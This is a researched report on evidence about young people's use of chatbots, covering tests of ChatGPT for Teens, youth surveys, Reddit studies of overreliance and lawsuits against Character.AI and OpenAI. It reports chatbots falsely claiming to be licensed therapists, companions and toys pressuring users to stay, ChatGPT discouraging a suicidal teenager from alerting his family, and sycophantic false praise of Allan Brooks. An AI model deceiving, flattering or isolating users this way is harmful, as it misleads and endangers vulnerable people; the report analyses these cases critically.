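ChatGPT's messages were about half as long after the launch, but their language was harder. On matched prompts about mental health, the average reading level rose from grade 8.1 to grade 9.7, which is about the difference between a 13-year-old and a 15-year-old American. The share of replies at ninth-grade level or above rose from 35% to 64%.

Common Sense Media measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

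*grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59*

The formula doesn't take into account the length of the whole reply. If the sentences stayed the same length, a rise of 1.6 grades would mean about 14 more syllables in every 100 words. Much of the increase probably came from clinical vocabulary such as "electrolytes", "compensatory running" and "phantosmia", which means smelling something that isn't there. The formula is crude, since it scores "grandmother" as harder than "sepsis", and the testers didn't ask any teenagers what they had understood. Still, advice to get urgent help is no use to a 13-year-old who can't understand it. ChatGPT also wrote in much the same way for accounts that gave an age of 13 as for those that gave 17.

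The clinicians judged many of the crisis replies medically sound and some better than those from before the launch. ChatGPT refused to help with harmful dieting, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the user to speak to her mother and see a doctor.

In some replies, ChatGPT recommended a doctor and then offered to do part of the doctor's job. When a tester asked why she had got her period at 13, ChatGPT correctly replied that the timing varies and that a paediatrician could check whether puberty had started unusually early. It then asked how old she was when her period began, so that it could tell her whether that was within the usual range. Common Sense Media argues that such offers make the doctor seem optional. That is a fair concern with symptoms that need an examination, but less so for the usual age range, a simple fact that any health leaflet would include. By contrast,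 Sheen and colleagues criticised chatbots for giving young people health advice without asking about them first.

Test accounts could easily get finished homework answers from ChatGPT. In 80 tests with Study mode off, ChatGPT suggested switching to the mode, which gives hints, 91% of the time, but it completed the assignment in every test. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. Even with Study mode on, a pop-up often offered the choice "Show me the answer", and pupils could easily leave the mode during the hours a parent had set for it. Pupils can therefore switch at any time from a tutor to the kind of plain chatbot that lowered exam scores in the Turkish experiment.

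None of these tests measured factual accuracy in general. The homework results show whether ChatGPT completed an assignment, not whether its answers were right. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "Moderate risk" for trustworthiness, one of the product's better ratings. It credited ChatGPT with naming current crisis services, but faulted it for offering to stand in for a professional and for using difficult wording. The rating is little evidence of how often ChatGPT would invent a person like Thomas Harlow.

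On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how often it would give answers that look good but are only partly right. They had already found an example in OpenAI's own publicity, an interactive diagram of the ideal gas law. The law connects a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, so if the volume halves while the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles. Moving the diagram's sliders did not show the quantities affecting one another as the law describes. The diagram was meant for pupils still learning the law, who might not notice the error.

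### OpenAI's objections and the limits of the test

OpenAI disputes the results. A spokesperson said the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The company's most specific objection concerns parental alerts. Testers had conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI says much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

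Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than the roughly three hours that OpenAI says alerts need, and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion. It also received four alerts on two older accounts that testers had used for weeks, and infers that alerts depend on an account's history of worrying conversations. But the older accounts had also had plenty of time to finish linking, so either explanation could account for the alerts. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can help show which is right, and the report does not give their number. Testers could settle this by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

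Even so, a parent who linked an account in August could easily have thought that the alerts worked immediately. Common Sense Media writes that OpenAI updated its help page to mention the delay only after reviewing the assessment. The help page also says that trained reviewers check a concern about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out, and that the alerts "are not real-time monitoring".

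OpenAI also told Fried that its own larger-scale data shows ChatGPT displayed more hotline information to users under 18 during the period. This could be true even if the test is right, because more teenagers may have written about a crisis, or ChatGPT may have shown hotlines where they weren't needed, as it did with ADHD. To resolve this, OpenAI would have to publish the share of serious messages that received a hotline number before and after the launch.

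Other disagreements are about what the product should do. OpenAI says it consulted teenagers and education experts before deciding to let pupils leave Study mode during the scheduled hours. Common Sense Media treats this as a failure of a parental control. The help page narrowly supports OpenAI, since it describes the hours as a setting for how new chats start, but parents who read only the setting's name could reasonably expect it to do more than that.

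The result on age is also open to dispute. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, in which they wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned their age but never switched them to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that its system needs several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some added protection. The test shows that a child who gives a false age can go at least a week without the full protections, even after telling the chatbot the truth. It was too short to show that the system would never have switched the accounts.

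OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of such a change from those of the teenage mode. This weakens almost every result of the before-and-after comparison. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped. If the questions had disappeared from those replies too, the cause would probably have been a new model rather than the teenage mode.

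The researchers also did not calculate how often different people would have scored the same reply the same way. This matters little for counting hotline numbers or question marks, but more for judging whether a reply simulates feelings or encourages the user to stay. For those judgments, the published quotations are better evidence than any total. The test also left out voice conversations and the settings that make ChatGPT's style warmer or more enthusiastic. Torney and Radesky had asked about those settings before the test. The settings deserve a separate test because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate.

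The tester is an advocacy group that campaigns for children's online safety, and alarming results help it gain attention. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that the group also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. This funding may give it a reason to be lenient. OpenAI saw a draft and could suggest factual corrections, but had no say over the findings. Other researchers could repeat the test for the price of a few subscriptions, which would be the best protection against bias in either direction.

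### Talking toys and goodbyes

Toys with built-in chatbots can raise the same problems with much younger children. For its 2025 *Trouble in Toyland* report, the American consumer group PIRG tested four such toys, and some acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. The tactic resembles the "I need you" messages from companion apps, which made adults want to quit. A four-year-old may react differently, because she may never have seen the tactic before and may believe that she has made her toy sad.

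Adults talked to the toys in PIRG's test, so it shows that some toys objected to a goodbye, but not that this kept children playing longer. Four toys also can't represent a market that changes every Christmas. A better test would let children play with two versions of the same toy, one that simply says goodbye and one that objects, with a parent in the room and a short time limit.

The dismayed replies to goodbyes attracted less attention than other faults. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that tests by consumer groups found sexually explicit content and safety hazards in some AI toys, including a teddy bear called Kumma. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales and began a safety audit, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy had evidently been able to use those models in a teddy bear despite ChatGPT's minimum age. A company can filter out explicit words more easily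 than a sad reply to a goodbye, which contains no forbidden word.

### Chatbots that misstate what they are

Some chatbots give false information about themselves. Common Sense Media tested companion apps including Character.AI, Replika and Nomi in 2025 and found that the companions routinely claimed to be real and to have emotions, despite the apps' disclaimers. That year, the technology site 404 Media reported that chatbots on Instagram claimed to be licensed therapists and gave made-up licence numbers when asked for credentials.

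These claims arise in much the same way as in the Thomas Harlow example. If a model's instructions tell it to play a therapist, the plausible answer to "Are you qualified?" is yes, and the model can invent a licence number as easily as a stranger's birthday. The instructions make the problem worse by giving the model a reason to stay in the role. Users want that in fiction, but it becomes a problem when a user stops role-playing and sincerely asks who is answering.

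A chatbot's false claim about what it is can do more damage than a wrong date, because young people decide how far to trust a source based on what they know about it. Almost all the children in Murugavel and Girouard's study sensibly chose a doctor over a chatbot for questions about their health. When a chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, that same preference for professionals gives them a reason to trust it. They could look up the licence in an official register, but a distressed 14-year-old is unlikely to know that one exists.

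General-purpose assistants are usually more honest when asked directly. According to Common Sense Media, ChatGPT for Teens said it had no feelings when testers asked, and it firmly refused requests for romantic role-play. But when a tester wrote to it as if to a partner, asking for instance whether it was cheating on her, it answered in that role. It also used phrases such as "I'm concerned" in its ordinary replies.

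A chatbot can also give the impression of expertise without claiming any. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, which assessed four leading assistants, warns that an "empathetic tone and professional presentation" hide the limits of what they can do for a teenager in distress. Such a reply may contain no false statements, so checking for them would not reveal the problem. A tester could instead ask young readers who they thought had written the reply, what training they thought the writer had, and whether they still saw any reason to talk to someone else.

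## What young people report in surveys and online posts

Researchers survey real young people or read their online posts to learn what they think of chatbots, which persona tests can't show. Both methods depend on people describing themselves accurately, which is hard when they are describing a habit.

### Can AI tell true from false?

In its March survey, Common Sense Media (2026) asked children aged 9 to 17 whether the statement "AI can tell the difference between things that are true and things that are ..." was true or false. Only 35% chose "false", which the organisation counts as correct, and most of them chose "probably false" rather than "definitely false". Another 42% thought the statement was true, and 23% didn't know. Children who said they knew a lot about how AI works did hardly better, at 37%.

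According to a note beside the results, the correct answers reflect the "current consensus" about AI. "False" is the better answer if "can tell" has its ordinary meaning, since someone who can tell two twins apart gets it right nearly every time, and a chatbot that corrects a famous rumour can still invent Thomas Harlow. Marking "true" as wrong is still a little unfair to the children who chose it, because "can tell" might also mean "can often tell", and models often can. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the models' internal probabilities were a fair guide to which answers were right, and the chatbots in NPR's test rejected most of the false stories.

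The 42% therefore includes both children who overtrust AI and children who know that chatbots make mistakes but read the statement generously. A clearer statement would be "A chatbot can sound just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right", which is true and closer to what a child needs to know. Another item, "AI is responsible for the things it says", has a similar problem, because some of the 40% who called it true may have meant only that the words came from the AI.

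In the same survey, 73% of children had heard from their school or a teacher that year about what they should and shouldn't use AI for in schoolwork, but only 51% had heard how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. The second figure was 42% at ages 9 to 12 and 58% among the older groups. A single remark in class would have counted, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the children learned. In *New data*, a newsletter article about the survey, the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who advised on it, writes that when she told her four-year-old that ChatGPT can make mistakes, he thought about it and replied, "No, I think it's always right."

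### Whom they would ask first

Common Sense Media also asked children whom they would turn to first with different kinds of questions. For questions about their health or body, 73% chose a trusted adult and 12% chose a chatbot. Among children who use AI every day, 27% chose a chatbot. Older children chose a chatbot more often than younger children did.

| Would ask a chatbot first about | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
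|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |
| Health or body | 9% | 11% | 19% |

The health figures are much lower than the 40% of children in Murugavel and Girouard's study who preferred a chatbot to a grown-up who was not a doctor. Those children had to choose between the two, while survey respondents could also choose a friend, someone else or no one. The survey also gave parents, teachers and counsellors as examples of a trusted adult, and many children probably feel differently about asking their own mother than about asking "a grown-up".

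The rise with age is compatible with the earlier finding that younger teenagers trust AI companions more than older ones do, because choosing whom to ask depends on more than trust. A 17-year-old may doubt chatbots more than her younger brother does and still ask one first, because nobody at home can help with calculus or because she doesn't want to discuss contraception with her father.

### Calling a chatbot accurate and checking it

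For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues surveyed about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025. All had used a chatbot. In each country, more than two-thirds described a chatbot they used at least weekly as accurate, but no more than half regularly checked the information they got from chatbots.

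| Share of teenagers who | United States | Brazil | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often or almost always check chatbot information against other sources | 44% | 50% | 26% |
| Have had some teaching on identifying or verifying AI-generated content | 64% | 75% | 40% |
| Think AI has a positive impact on young people | 43% | 68% | 39% |
| Use chatbots every day | 36% | 46% | 20% |
| Feel that they use chatbots too much | 32% | 17% | 24% |

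Brazilian teenagers were the most enthusiastic about AI and checked its answers the most, while French teenagers were the least enthusiastic and checked the least. General suspicion of AI evidently doesn't lead teenagers to check specific facts, such as dates. Teaching may explain the pattern, since the French teenagers had also received the least, but three countries are too few to show that. French teenagers also use chatbots less, perhaps for questions that matter less.

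Not checking a chatbot is consistent with calling it accurate, and may even be sensible if the chatbot is nearly always right. The survey can't show whether teenagers check the answers that most need it. The accuracy rating is also likely to be favourable, because it covers only chatbots that teenagers use every week, and those who found a chatbot unreliable may have stopped using it. In the questionnaire from the Digital Wellness Lab (2026), the Boston Children's Hospital research group that ran the survey, respondents rated chatbots on a five-point scale from "accurate" to its opposite. Google sponsored the study and has paid its lead researcher for consulting.

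People also tend to overstate how often they do what they know they should. The adults in Li and colleagues' experiment rarely reported a chatbot's errors, although they could have checked for them. Some teenagers use the chatbot itself for checking. One 17-year-old American told Bickham and colleagues that she asks it to check her maths answers before she hands them in, which may catch her own mistakes but not the chatbot's.

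### What they say they gain

Most young people who use chatbots say they benefit. Powers-O'Brien and Rochman (2025) surveyed 1,000 American AI users aged 15 to 18 for *Generative AI in Uncertain Times*, with support from TikTok and a video-game trade association. 30% chose convenience as the main benefit and 18% chose speed. Six in ten felt safe using AI, although 44% said its behaviour sometimes freaked them out.

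In the three-country survey, 61% of American, 68% of French and 84% of Brazilian teenagers agreed that chatbots help them understand material more deeply. Many had also asked chatbots for personal advice. Among those who acted on it, about 80% in the United States and Brazil and 58% in France said it had improved their situation. Some of the advice was very ordinary. A 14-year-old French boy who had fallen out with a friend said the chatbot told him to talk to the friend. In each country, at least half of those who asked for advice had also asked a parent or a friend about the same subject.

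ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* reports on a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which 19.1% of American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for emotional or psychological advice. Of these users, almost 92% considered the advice helpful, and nearly two-thirds had not told anyone about it.

These reports are weak evidence about learning. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who practised with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. Reports about feelings deserve more weight, because a girl who says she felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot is the best judge of that, though she can't know how she would have felt if she had called a friend instead.

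### A month without AI

Common Sense Media asked children who used AI how hard it would be to stop for a month, and 80% thought it would be "not too hard" or "not at all hard". Among daily users, 42% expected it to be somewhat or very hard, though only 11% chose "very hard".

Finding something hard to give up is only a rough sign of dependence. Many adults would struggle to go a month without a search engine. "AI" in this survey included search summaries and school learning tools, so some children may have been thinking of practical trouble with homework. In a separate question, 16% of children who used AI for homework said they found it difficult to start or finish homework without AI, compared with 28% of those who used it for schoolwork every day. These children might have had difficulty anyway, since children who struggle to concentrate or to learn maths use AI for schoolwork more often.

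A third question came closer to measuring emotional reliance. Among AI users, 11% agreed that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do. This rose to 22% among those who found it hard to make friends and 25% among those who had discussed their feelings with AI. 29% of AI users gave at least one of the three answers that the researchers counted as a sign of dependency, and about 4% gave all three. The 4% is probably the better guide to how many children have a serious problem, although even those children might just find AI very useful.

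Bickham and colleagues report much higher figures. Among American teenagers who used chatbots daily, 49% felt a need to consult one before making decisions and 46% said they thought of their chatbot as a real person, compared with 18% of less frequent users on both questions. These results may partly reflect how the survey recruited respondents, who had signed up with survey companies and were paid. A few people in such surveys agree with almost everything to finish quickly. If they also say that they use chatbots every day, they inflate the figures for daily users. The researchers included questions to identify inattentive respondents, but such questions rarely identify all of them.

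Whether teenagers feel they use chatbots too much isn't a reliable measure of overuse. Brazilian teenagers used them most but were the least likely to feel they overdid it. A teenager whose friends all use a chatbot every day may not worry about doing the same, while one in a more sceptical country may feel guilty about using it far less.

### Loneliness and the direction of cause

In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily AI users said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used AI less often or never. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between weekly and monthly users could easily be due to chance. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 on average, versus 8.5 for children who never used AI.

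The survey's main figure is that 54% of children who use AI daily are lonely. Nesi reverses this, writing that 54% of lonely children use AI daily. Combining the loneliness figures with the number of children in each group suggests that about 29% of lonely children use AI daily, compared with about 20% of other children.

Several explanations fit these figures. Lonely children may turn to AI for company, or heavy use may make children lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Both could be true, with loneliness and heavy use reinforcing each other. A third factor, such as age, could also explain the link. Daily use rises from 17% at ages 9 to 12 to 30% at 16 and 17, so if older teenagers are also lonelier, loneliness and daily use would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A family move or a bout of depression could also make a child both lonelier and more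 likely to use AI heavily.

Chatbots could relieve loneliness and still be more popular with lonely children. Similarly, painkillers relieve headaches, but people who took one today are more likely to have had a headache than people who didn't. This may explain why 57% of daily users in Bickham and colleagues' American sample said their chatbot made them feel less lonely, while daily users in the other survey were lonelier than average.

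The University of Ottawa reports that about 21% of 39,761 pupils surveyed in grades 4 to 12 at four Ontario school boards had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships. These pupils were more likely than the others to have serious emotional problems, to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to anyone. With so many pupils, the link is almost certainly real, but the survey can't show whether the chatbot use or the difficulties came first.

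### Following the same people over time

A longitudinal study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can do better. Suppose that researchers measure children's loneliness and chatbot use in January and again in June. They can then estimate two equations:

*loneliness in June = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January*

*chatbot use in June = c × chatbot use in January + d × loneliness in January*

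If *b* is above zero, children who used chatbots more in January were lonelier in June than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *d* is above zero, lonelier children went on to use chatbots more. Both could be above zero.

Two rounds of survey questions are not enough, because some children are always lonelier than others and always use chatbots more, which can make it look as if one leads to the other. With three or more rounds, researchers can compare each child with their own usual level and see whether a month of unusually heavy use comes before a lonelier month. They would also need to ask about events between rounds, such as a break-up or a change of school, and separate use for companionship from use for homework. Usage records would be better than children's memories. The study would also have to retain the loneliest children and heaviest users, who may be the most likely to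 drop out.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, describes the longitudinal evidence on adolescents as especially limited. It cites one study of Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes what appears to be the same result and adds that the wish for escape and company helped explain the link between poor mental health and later dependence. This supports the idea that troubled teenagers turn to AI, at least in China, though the outcome studied was mental health rather than loneliness.

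*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that whether chatbot use or loneliness came first depended on how researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

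*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. But the study surveyed them only twice, so it is hard to tell whether their contact with others fell before their well-being did. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots later had slightly more social anxiety, which predicted loneliness, but feeling supported was also directly linked to slightly less loneliness. The researchers warn against treating any of these links as causal.

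Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot would avoid much of this difficulty, but trials in adults, including the one by Fang and colleagues, have not settled the question. Some better evidence on teenagers is coming. According to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), Ha's team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months to see when digital interactions help or harm their relationships and mental health. Because everyone in the study will start with a partner, it may reveal little about teenagers without one.

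### Teenagers who want to stop

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) looked for accounts of what it is like to be unable to stop using a chatbot, which surveys with fixed answers can't convey. They collected posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI with over 2.5 million members. The posts dated from January 2023 to April 2025 and contained terms such as "addict", "attach", "quit" and "I can't live without". After removing duplicates and deleted posts, they had 5,535.

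Reddit profiles seldom give an age, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to pick out posts by people aged 13 to 17. It selected 497 posts, which a manual check reduced to 318, from 291 accounts. On a sample of 100 posts, the model's judgement agreed fairly well with a researcher's, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers describe the posters as having disclosed their ages, but their instructions to the model also accepted posts that only implied a teenage writer. Nobody could verify the ages, so some of the posts may be by adults.

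One researcher then coded the posts, discussing difficult decisions with the team. To identify signs of addiction, the team used psychologist Mark Griffiths's six-component model. The table shows the most common sign the researchers recorded under each component. A post could count under several components.

| Component | Most common sign | Posts (of 318) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict: wanting to use it and feeling bad about it | Frustration with their own use | 60 |
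| Salience: it dominates thoughts and daily life | Attachment to the characters | 43 |
| Withdrawal: distress without it | Anger or sadness about changes to the site | 22 |
| Relapse: stopping and starting again | Returning after quitting | 15 |
| Tolerance: needing more of it | Casual use that grew | 13 |
| Mood modification: using it to change how one feels | Using it to feel better | 13 |

Some of these signs are weaker evidence of addiction than their labels suggest. People complain about updates to software they merely like, and only five posts described thinking about the characters after quitting. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* quotes Namvarpour as saying that the pattern suggests "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". This is plausible for the worst cases, such as a teenager who reported 89 hours of screen time in a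 week. But the researchers searched for words like "addict" and sorted the results by a theory of addiction, so they were bound to find posts that fitted it. They acknowledge that the theory may oversimplify what the teenagers felt.

The posts are most useful for understanding why teenagers struggle to quit Character.AI. Many had turned to it for comfort, so they went back when they had a bad day after deleting it, and reinstalling took only a moment. Some felt guilty about leaving the characters. One wrote, "I feel like I abandoned them" (the researchers reworded all the posts so that nobody could trace them). Others had let friendships or hobbies lapse and had little to return to, or found it hard to leave a story that could always continue. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, curiosity kept adults in the conversation for a minute or two after a goodbye. The teenagers' reasons are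 different, and a chatbot that says a polite farewell would not remove them.

Some teenagers stopped or cut down. In 18 posts, they described losing interest once they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do, and in 17 they said they left because stricter filters had made the chatbot dull. The first group's accounts suggest that loneliness had been driving their use, and 24 posts gave loneliness or isolation as a reason for using the site. But use may also increase loneliness, since 24 posts described it damaging relationships or deepening isolation.

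None of these numbers measures how common these problems are among teenage users. The 60 frustrated posts make up 19% of a collection that the researchers chose for its mentions of addiction, attachment and quitting, so they do not mean that 19% of teenage users are frustrated. Teenagers who use chatbots lightly have little reason to post about it, and some who use them constantly may never post either. If one in ten struggling teenagers posts about it, the 291 accounts would represent about 2,900 teenagers. If one in a hundred does, they would represent about 29,000. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, or how many teenagers used the site in those years.

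Estimating a rate would require a random sample of Character.AI users, which is hard to get without the company's help. Only 2% of the British children in Ofcom's tracking data visited Character.AI, so a general survey would have to reach about 25,000 children to find 500 users.

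## What lawsuits and company documents show

Researchers rarely see a company's records of how young people use its chatbot, but a lawsuit can force the company to hand them over. Few of the cases about chatbots and minors have publicly reached that stage, and the documents they have produced vary greatly in how much they prove.

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives one side's account. In its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that the state thinks it is true but has yet to prove it. If the defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A refusal to dismiss the case is therefore not evidence that the allegations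 are true, and a settlement usually ends a case before anyone rules on the facts.

Internal documents are better evidence of what a company knew or wanted. They come out through reporters or through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must give the other its relevant documents.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Setzer had a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the app's characters. Garcia blamed the product's design. She said in her complaint that characters had presented themselves as a real person, a licensed therapist and an adult lover, and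 that the company had released the app knowing it could be dangerous to children. She said these false claims helped create her son's attachment.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its characters' words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. She also treated the app as a product under product liability law, but only in relation to Garcia's complaints about defects in the app, not about ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check counts as a defect in the app, while a character's false statement about history or medicine would probably count as an expressed idea. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it may be more useful to families who object to engagement-seeking design than to those who object to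 hallucinations.

Character.AI settled the case and several similar suits in 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to a later article by Harrison Dupré. No jury heard the case, and the court never decided whether the design had caused the boy's attachment or his death. The company had meanwhile stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, by Giella, quotes the company as calling such steps "more conservative than our peers".

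### The sale of Character.AI and its chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, which the company blamed on high development costs. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A company can hold users' attention and still fail as a business, because every reply uses computing power, and long conversations evidently didn't bring in enough money to cover that cost.

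Character.AI planned to auction its platform and its users' conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the conversations came from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The package also included location data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The first proposed terms did not limit how the buyer could use or resell the data. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, while the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

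The terms have since changed. Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but would receive other users' chats so that those users could carry on with the same characters. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The judge must still approve both deals after a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

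The company's promise about under-18s may protect fewer people than it seems to. Its announcement doesn't mention adults who used the service as minors, such as a 19-year-old who confided in a character at 15, or minors whom its records list as adults because they registered that way. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, whatever their age now.

The risk scores are the most direct evidence about what the company knew. They show that it could flag individual users, but not what the scores measured or what staff did about them. Researchers would need records like these to learn how many teenagers on the site were in trouble, but a sale to a private buyer gives them no access.

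### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They blame the chatbot's tendency to agree with him, its imitation of a close friend, and a memory that carried what he confided from one conversation to the next. They say he eventually exchanged as many as 650 messages a day with ChatGPT.

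The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes some of those messages from the family's complaint. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave out a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. It added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If the quotation fairly represents the conversation, this is far worse than a companion app's teasing goodbye, because ChatGPT steered a boy in danger away from people who could have helped him.

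OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company blamed misuse of the product and noted that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that the family had quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both sides' quotations could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and also discourage a user from letting his family know.

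The most useful document in the case may be a statement that OpenAI published on the day the family sued. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones, as the effects of the model's safety training fade. This carries more weight than an allegation because the company was admitting a fault in its own product. It also links engagement to safety, since anything that lengthens a conversation takes the user to the point where the safeguards are weakest. Most of the experiments used conversations too short to show this.

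The Raine case appears to have had no reported verdict or settlement as of early December 2026. It is one of dozens of private suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that California's courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that ChatGPT "consistently provides responses that prolong conversation" and suggests further topics, and that OpenAI intends it to do so. According to the state, longer conversations let the company collect more training data and sell more subscriptions. The state also objects to the memory feature, which was on by default, and to ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language, which it says may confuse young users about what they are talking to.

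Florida argues that OpenAI's advertising presents ChatGPT as fit for almost any task, including health care and running a farm, without mentioning that it makes mistakes. The state contrasts Altman's promise of a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" with examples of bad advice. In one, ChatGPT gave wrong tax guidance and added, "You do NOT need a CPA" (an accountant). In a study the complaint cites, two people told a chatbot about nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

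That second example is alarming, but the study's overall result is milder than the complaint suggests. People who used AI to identify their condition were wrong about as often as people who didn't, so the chatbots failed to help but did not make their self-diagnoses less accurate. OpenAI can also reply that ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, even if the advertisements don't.

The most serious example of false advice concerns a Texas college student whom the complaint calls a "teen". According to his parents' suit, ChatGPT assured him that he could safely combine two drugs, and he died after taking them. The tone of the answer gave him no reason to doubt it. No court has yet tested the parents' account.

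The clearest case of both behaviours involves an adult, Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. For weeks, ChatGPT told him that his mathematical musings had broken modern cryptography. When he asked whether this was role-play, it replied that it was real. It also told him that he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The false statements kept him talking, and further conversations produced more of them. Brooks eventually caught the error, but a teenager with less experience might take longer.

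Much of the rest of the complaint summarises published research, and in places it stretches the findings.

| What Florida alleges | What it cites | What weakens the point |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prolongs conversations on purpose | Its replies, and OpenAI's gain from longer use | The passage cites no internal document stating that purpose, and OpenAI says it doesn't aim for time spent |
| It agrees with users regardless of truth | "Yes" about ten times as often as "no" in 47,000 conversations | "Yes" may often have been the right answer |
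| It is unreliable about the news | Problems in 45% of chatbots' answers | The figure counts missing sources as well as errors |
| Teenagers show signs of addiction to chatbots "like ChatGPT" | Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied | The posts came from a forum about Character.AI |
| Heavy users are lonelier and more dependent | The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues | The participants were adults and chose how much to use it |

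The state also says OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to manipulate people, while OpenAI says the worst episode was a mistake in an update that it withdrew within days. Discovery could help settle this, since the company's internal messages should show whether anyone wanted the chatbot to flatter users or only wanted the higher ratings that came with flattery.

### Eight states on one day, and two more in November

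On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states share the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The suits are therefore closer to one shared argument than to eight separate investigations.

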